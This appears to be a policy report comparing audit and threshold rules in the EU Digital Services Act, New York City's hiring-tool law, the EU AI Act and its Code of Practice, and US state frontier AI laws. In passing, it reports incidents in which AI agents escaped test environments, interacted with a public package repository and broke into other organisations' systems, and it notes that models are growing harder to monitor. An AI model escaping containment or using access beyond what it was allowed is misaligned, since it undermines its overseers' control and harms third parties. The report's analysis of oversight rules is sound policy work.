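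Researchers have begun to examine how the auditors reach their opinions. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studies four reports from the first round, including those by the accounting firm EY on Facebook and Instagram and by KPMG on TikTok, and argues for auditing the platforms' algorithms to strengthen compliance. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) covers sampling and the legal analysis of content. Nobody can read everything on a large platform, so an auditor who wants to know how much illegal content remains has to choose which posts to examine, and someone has to decide whether each one breaks the law.

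Audits are only one part of enforcing the DSA. In December 2025, the Commission imposed its first fine under the law, €120 million on X, for shortcomings in its advertising transparency and for misleading users with its verification badges. It had opened proceedings against X two years earlier, before any audit report was public. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Even a simple threshold needs a well-staffed regulator to enforce it. The Commission spent €46 million on enforcing the DSA in 2025, most of it covered by fees charged to the designated companies.

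### Who counts as a user

Several companies have gone to court over their designation or the method of counting users. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods on its site. The DSA treats only the second activity as an online platform, since a shop that displays its own goods is not hosting anyone else's information. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users, well above the threshold for designation. Zalando argued that the number was about 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales, which would put it well below the threshold.

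The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, sided with the Commission against Zalando in September 2025. Under the DSA, someone who sees another seller's offer counts as a user even without buying anything. For products that both Zalando and others sold, the site showed a single page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or similar option. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission was entitled to count them all, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025). The Law Society of Ireland Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* reported that Zalando said it would appeal.

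Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the rule violated the company's fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and equality before the law. The General Court accepted that the duties could be costly and did interfere with Amazon's business, but found the interference justified. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025) explains that platforms with more than 45 million users may expose a large number of people to illegal content, so a threshold based on user numbers is neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate. The court did not have to find that 45 million was the best possible number to reach that conclusion. AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reported that Amazon also intended to appeal.

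Meta and TikTok had more success in a dispute over the yearly supervisory fee that designated companies pay the Commission. The fee depends on a company's number of users and may not exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income. According to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission calculated the 2023 fees by estimating user numbers with data from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. Both companies argued that the Commission had miscounted their users.

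The court annulled the fee decisions in September 2025 because the Commission had attached its counting method to decisions on individual companies. The DSA required the Commission to set out the method in a delegated act, a general rule that it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. The court found no error in the companies' duty to pay. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgments of the General Court in Case T-55/24 and T-58/24* (2025).

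Besides these fees, the method for counting users affects which services reach the DSA's 45 million line. The DSA allows the Commission to adopt a general counting method but does not require it to. In August 2026, Brandstätter reported in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that the lack of a clear method left smaller and mixed services unsure whether they fell under the Commission's direct supervision. The method hardly matters to the designation of very large services such as Facebook, which are far above the line, but it matters a great deal for a service near the line or one like Zalando that is only partly a platform.

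### New York leaves the decision to employers

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses such a tool. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

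The law covers a tool that produces a score, ranking or similar output and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the agency's rules, a tool meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached by other means. Whether the law applies therefore depends partly on how the employer uses the tool.

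Suppose two companies rent the same program, which gives each CV a score out of 100. The first interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score no more weight than work experience or a recruiter's opinion, so it doesn't need one. The law protects someone who applies to both companies only at the first. An outsider can't easily check how much weight the second company gives the score.

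The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, women have an impact ratio of 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 justifies a closer look for possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report these ratios but sets no minimum, so the audit is closer to an evaluation than to a compliance audit.

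The auditor may also have trouble getting the evidence. The law places its duties on the employer, but most employers rent their tools from software companies, and neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the system or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

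### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

*Null Compliance* (2024) examines how employers responded in the first months of enforcement. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers, mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, along with leading internship providers. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers told them to record anything that might qualify, then removed the false matches. They also had the consumer organisation Consumer Reports email the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

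They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit report. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both documents.

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have been waiting for an auditor or have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Some may also have decided that the law didn't cover their tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that publish an audit but cannot tell how many of the others should have done so.

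The employers that did publish audits reported good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, however, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

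Withholding a bad result could be a rational choice. The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one continuous violation over a year, while an unfavourable report could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The researchers' findings fit this explanation but don't prove that employers were hiding bad results.

The sample favours employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. A count of audits may also miss some of the law's effects. One company told the researchers that it had complied by no longer using automated tools for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law's most useful effect may prove to be making employers examine what their tools do. They recommend that coverage depend on a tool's purpose, so that the law applies to any program that scores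 or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. They also want all audit reports in one public collection.

### The state comptroller checks the city agency

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate checks on compliance.

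According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years, and only 3 of the 12 test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the complaint line went to the right place. Few applicants would know enough to complain anyway, since they can't see how an employer weighs a score. The city agency also checked 32 companies itself and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies.

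Seventeen possible violations among 32 companies suggest that many employers were ignoring or misreading the law, and that a more careful regulator could have noticed. But to confirm any of these violations, the agency would have to establish how the employer used its tool. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

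### What carries over to AI models

The DSA's numerical threshold has been much easier to enforce than New York's definition. Companies have disputed their user counts, but the Commission could designate them without their agreement, and nearly all of those due for an audit published a report. In New York, an employer could avoid the audit by interpreting the definition in its own favour, and usually nobody would check.

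The regulators' resources and powers also explain part of the difference. The Commission supervises about two dozen services, has more than a hundred staff for the work and can impose very large fines. The city agency is responsible for a very large number of employers, and its fines are small. A stronger regulator might make a vague trigger work better, and even a clear trigger might achieve little if no regulator enforces it.

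Company safety frameworks also let developers decide whether their own duties apply, and OpenAI's Critical rating shows that a developer does not always decide in its own favour. But that rating did not require OpenAI to admit an outside auditor or to publish results that others could use against it in court. New York's employers risked both an audit and a lawsuit, so their behaviour may be a better guide to what developers would do if crossing a capability threshold triggered a compulsory audit with published findings.

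However, lawmakers can't simply copy the DSA's solution for AI models, because dangerous capabilities have to be brought out by testing rather than counted like users. Outside firms could estimate Zalando's visitor numbers without the company's help. With a model, weak elicitation can hide a dangerous capability, and before release outsiders need the developer's consent to test. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by starting from training compute, which can be counted.

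User numbers also tend to change slowly enough for a procedure that takes months. The DSA allows a delay of four months after a notice before duties apply. If OpenAI's duties for GPT-6 Astra had begun four months after its first warning, the model would already have been in public use for about three months.

Lawmakers could adapt one idea from the Zalando judgment. Zalando could not show which visitors to leave out, so the court allowed the Commission to count them all. An AI law could likewise treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold whenever the developer can't show that it hasn't. OpenAI took this approach voluntarily with Astra. To make it binding, the law would have to set how much evidence is enough to rule out a crossing and empower someone other than the developer to decide whether the evidence meets that standard.

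## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: outside evaluation above a compute line

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places the burden of proof on developers, much as the Zalando judgment does. A model whose training took more than 10^25 operations counts as one of the most capable unless its developer persuades the European Commission that it is not. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator. A voluntary Code of Practice does, though whether that requirement applies often depends on the developer's own comparison of the new model with an older one.

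### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The Act has rules for all general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". This is the risk that abilities specific to the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

The AI Act applies stricter rules to models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The Act names no test for this, so in practice compute serves as a proxy for capability. The European Commission's official online edition of *Article 51* states that a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains that this figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that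 this group would change over time.

According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, the compute total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data. This answers one of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about how to count compute.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that developers should know in advance, because training on this scale takes considerable planning. A company that plans a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, spread evenly over 100 days, would cross the 10^25 threshold on day 20, but the two weeks begin as soon as it knows from its plans that it will cross.

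When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on what the model can do. For example, a company that used a great deal of computing to train a mediocre model could submit the model's poor test results. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the stricter rules apply. The developer therefore supplies the first measurement of capability, as it does under a company framework, but a public authority decides whether to accept it.

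### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. This power could cover models that perform much better than their training compute suggests, such as OpenAI's o1-mini.

The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. They fall into four groups:

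- **Scale.** The Commission looks at the number of weights and other parameters in the model, the size or quality of its training data and its training compute. Cost, training time or energy use can help it estimate the compute.
- **Inputs and outputs.** A model that works with biological sequences, for instance, may raise different concerns from one that only handles text.
- **Capability.** This covers test results, the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use.
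- **Reach.** The Commission considers the number of registered users. It must presume a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

These criteria combine several possible bases for a trigger, and none is decisive alone. They leave the Commission a lot of discretion, so the outcome is harder to predict than it would be under a count of operations. The Commission also has to find the model first, since a developer below the line has no clear threshold for when to notify it. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons.

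### Who can move the line

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, the same kind of general rule that it should have used for counting platform users. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to block a delegated act and can extend this by another three.

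This is much quicker than passing a new law. But the Act sets no timetable or formula for changes, unlike the Digital Services Act, which uses a fixed share of the population. The Commission therefore has to decide when a change is necessary.

The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules thought in July 2025 that this point was near. Their statement appears in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the rules hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They had written the rules assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. The threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

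They suggested that the Commission update the figure, create a quick way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capability, or announce that it would enforce the rules only against risks specific to the frontier. A higher figure would let a small regulator concentrate on the newest models. It would also drop older models that are still dangerous, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a rival releases a better one.

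The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, did not change the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 and shows no amendment to Article 51. The Omnibus postponed rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

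### The developer's own risk tiers

The Code's Safety and Security chapter gives developers of systemic-risk models one way to meet their duties under the Act. A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Companies can choose not to sign, but they must then convince the AI Office that they comply by other means.

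In its framework, the developer must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers. It defines the tiers by what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as an estimate of the probability of harm. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

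The developer must then explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin, because tests may not bring out the model's full abilities, people may get around safeguards, and the model's abilities may improve after the test. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has dealt with the problem, which can mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

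Stelling and colleagues found that companies attached no measurable conditions to words such as "acceptable". The Code improves on this by requiring measurable tiers, but the developer still chooses where each tier begins, and reaching one of these capability thresholds does not trigger an outside evaluation under the Code.

### When outsiders must test a model

The Code's default is stricter than that. Independent external evaluators must test every systemic-risk model before it goes on the EU market, whatever tier it has reached. In the first draft, the signatories promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", possibly by the AI Office itself, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported. In the final version the developer appoints the evaluators, and there are two exceptions:

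- The developer can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already met the Code's requirements.
- The developer has searched early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and has not managed to appoint a qualified evaluator.

The search exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but a developer could also qualify for it after a half-hearted search, since evaluators may turn down a job that offers too little time or access. The Code provides some protection by requiring the developer to justify the lack of an evaluator in its Model Report, a detailed account of the model's risks and safeguards that it gives to the AI Office. The developer must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is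 acting in good faith and has supplied an interim version. The AI Office will therefore often first read the justification when the model is already in public use.

External evaluators should have much more access to a model than the public does. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of suitable access, including the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

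Under the Code's separate rule for testing after release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of a finding for at most 30 business days after learning of it. The rule for testing after release also has an exception for similarly safe models.

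### How a developer shows that a model is "similarly safe"

The comparison is separate for each kind of risk. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer networks but no better at biology, the developer would need an outside evaluator for the cyber risk but not for the biological risk.

The earlier model is called the safe reference model. The developer must know its design, abilities and safeguards well enough to make a comparison, as it does for its own models, and must have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

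1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as in the model's design or tools, that could be expected to increase the risk.

The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* likewise describes comparable benchmark performance as part of the test. This makes sense for smaller, cheaper versions of an existing model, because developers release many of them and a full outside evaluation of each would take evaluators' time without revealing much.

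The exception also largely determines how often outside evaluation occurs, and it depends on tests that the developer runs. Weak elicitation of the new model or an easy benchmark makes the two models look more alike. On the UK AISI's Zero Energy network, for instance, success rates alone would show no difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model was much faster. The Code calls for up-to-date benchmarks, which should rule out the most obviously easy ones, but even new benchmarks can soon become too easy.

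Small differences could also accumulate. If a developer treated a gain of two percentage points as negligible and used each new model as the reference for the next, five releases could add ten points without an outside evaluation. The AI Office could stop this by comparing the fifth model with the first, but it would need comparable results for both, obtained with equally good elicitation.

Providers justify their use of the exception in the Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge it. This is an advantage over purely voluntary frameworks, but the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the comparison before release.

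### Events that reopen an assessment

The Code combines regular reviews with reviews triggered by events. The chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute gives examples of events that should lead a developer to update its Model Report or reassess its framework if they cast serious doubt on its earlier conclusions.

| Event | What the developer must review |
|---|---|
| The model gains or loses abilities, for example through more training, new tools or more computing time per answer | Model Report |
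| People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different products | Model Report |
| One of the conditions occurs that the developer had said would undermine its safety argument | Model Report |
| New findings or better tests suggest that the earlier evaluation was wrong | Model Report |
| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | Model Report, and the framework if the event suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable |
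| Safeguards become less effective | Framework, and the Model Report if its conclusions no longer hold |
| The developer changes how it builds models in a way that could make their risks unacceptable | Framework |
| Six months pass | Model Report for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions such as an unchanged model |
| Twelve months pass | Framework |

An update requires a full risk assessment, so the rule on external evaluators applies again, though the developer need not repeat work that is still valid. If the developer deliberately makes a change that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The listed changes include giving the model more computing time per answer, which can add new abilities but doesn't count toward the 10^25 threshold.

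The developer must examine both whether it has followed the framework's rules and whether those rules are good enough. A compliance audit would address the first question and an adequacy assessment the second, but under the Code the developer may answer both itself. The Code mentions outside auditors only as one possible source of assurance.

### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission can also have a model tested without relying on evaluators chosen by the developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It can use independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

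If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million.

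The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), an invitation to a workshop on evaluators' qualifications, distinguishes the experts who work for the Commission from the evaluators whom developers hire under the Code. The workshop dealt only with evaluators hired by developers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Commission was preparing binding rules on how to conduct evaluations under the Act.

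### Secrecy as a duty on the people who look

The AI Act protects trade secrets by placing duties on those who receive the information, rather than by giving companies a general right to withhold it from the regulator. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect business secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must store it securely and delete it once it has served the purpose for which they obtained it.

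The Code of Practice requires developers to give the AI Office the full Model Report, redacting only what national security law requires them to. The public may see a summary. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, heavily redacting a report can oblige the company to bring in an outside reviewer.

Evaluators hired by a developer must have adequate security and agree to protect confidential information. The developer must include any available evaluators' reports with its Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and must let the evaluators control publication of their findings. A developer's confidentiality agreement with an evaluator can therefore limit what the AI Office sees, even though the Office can protect secrets. The Office can request more information or test the model itself, but both take time.

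### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. By then most of the leading Western developers had signed the Code. The part of the Commission's list quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

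Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The AI Office also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Commission used these requests to ask how developers secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. The Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had not submitted a required report on a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

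In October, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The following month, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked them how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

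The Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when information requests do not settle whether its developer complies. A developer that gives an unsatisfactory answer could therefore face a test it does not control.

The AI Office has also begun to define who qualifies as an evaluator. In July it presented a draft scoring system to 19 organisations experienced in the field. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, states that evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. A published standard would make it harder for a developer to pick a friendly evaluator or to claim that no qualified one exists.

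### Models that have not reached the market

The incidents of 2026 exposed a dispute about when the Act begins to apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Several of the models that escaped were still in internal testing, so a developer could argue from the literal wording that the Act did not cover them, even though they had entered other people's systems.

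The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This fits the purpose of the notification rule, under which developers report a model before they finish training it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, thinks there is no consensus. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on the idea of placing something on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an agent that accidentally breaks out of a simulation is being tested in those conditions.

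The answer also affects outside evaluation. The Code requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market, so a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research might never trigger it. Under the literal reading, the Act could not have required an outside test of GPT-6 Astra in the weeks when OpenAI suspected that the model was Critical but had not released it.

### Objections from industry and civil society

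When Meta refused to sign the Code, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His objection has some merit on outside evaluation, because Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but does not explicitly require them to use outsiders. The article also requires them to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Commission replies that external evaluators are a key part of that work. A company that rejects the Code may still show compliance by another method, but it gives up one that the Commission has already accepted.

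Industry also raises practical objections. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) points to the lack of technical standards for evaluations. The AI Office's scoring system does not solve this problem, because it covers the evaluators' qualifications and independence, not their test methods.

Civil society groups worry more that nobody will check what developers report. In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they called for full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

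The Commission says it has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers are sufficient, but told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, money and expertise. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The Code's drafters had called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit, and for higher pay and faster hiring to attract experts from the leading companies.

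The Code does give those officials some evidence. For each relevant evaluation, a Model Report must explain how the developer brought out the model's abilities and include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the testers asked and how the model answered. The AI Office can ask for many more. Five samples might reveal that testers treated the model's refusals as proof that it lacked an ability, but to confirm a claim that two models have the same ability, the AI Office would need the complete results or a test of its own.

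## Illinois: the first US state law to require yearly audits

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they have followed their safety frameworks. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill (SB) 315, on 6 July 2026. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, lets developers do this check themselves. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois audit as having "no analog in California or New York law", although legislators in both states had tried to pass an audit requirement.

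### The audits that California and New York dropped

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027 onwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and warned that it could give the public a false sense of security.

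Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). Legislators used some of the group's recommendations in the next bill, SB 53. According to a California Assembly analysis, one set of amendments required developers to state their own capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them.

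California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement to satisfy opponents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists other concessions, including raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The legislature also dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General adjust the definition of the companies covered.

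Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, even though it kept the 10^26 threshold and added one based on company size. His objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, since a small firm with a dangerous specialised model is exempt from its main duties. But those duties are much lighter than the ones he vetoed, so a threshold set too high or too low does less harm.

Early versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required a yearly independent audit, but the final law does not.

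| Bill or law | Outcome | Companies it covers | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Yes, from 2026 |
| SB 53, California | It has applied since January 2026. | Developers of models above 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No, though an earlier version had audits from 2030 |
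| RAISE Act, New York | It applies from January 2027. | Largely the same as SB 53 | No, though early versions had one |
| SB 315, Illinois | It applies from January 2027, with some duties a year later. | The same as SB 53 | Yes, from 2028 |

### What the two states require instead

California and New York rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's SB 53 sets no standard for what the framework must achieve. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the final bill, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

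California's SB 53 makes developers legally answerable for their own commitments, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way of checking whether developers keep them. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General.

California does have a procedure for reviewing whom its law covers. Every year, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Only the legislature can change the definitions.

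The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* questions whether this will be enough, because the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, methods become eight times as efficient in four years. A developer could then use 1.25 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold, to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The law would still cover older models that are no more capable.

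### Who needs an audit in Illinois, and from when

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The definition does not mention the compute used to produce synthetic training data, which the EU counts.

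The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, if a company already has a model above the compute threshold and its revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it qualifies on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty begins on 1 April 2029. It could release several models in the meantime. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear well after the duty begins.

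The yearly audit does not come sooner if a model shows a dangerous capability, an accident occurs or the developer releases a new model. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred, but the report does not trigger an extra audit. Developers can also release more than one model between audits, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart.

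The Illinois law avoids the European dispute over models that have not reached the market, because it covers a company once it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it ever sells access. The company's framework must address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

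Outsiders should also find it easier to spot a missing audit than they did with New York City's hiring law. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law, will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and anyone can compare it with what they know of companies' revenues and models.

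### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries on internal use and a ban on misleading statements about risk. The rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers are in other sections, but an auditor will still look at how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must describe this. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit more broadly than the Act does, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

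In its framework, the developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The legislature defined the harm but left each developer to decide what level of capability makes it a serious possibility.

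The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements to how the developer ensures compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

### A weak framework can pass

The audit checks whether a developer kept its promises, so its value depends on what the developer promised. Suppose one company promises that outside biologists will test every model before release, but it misses one model out of six. Another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate, and its managers consider it each time but decide against it. The first company would have to explain a deviation, while the second would pass without any outside testing.

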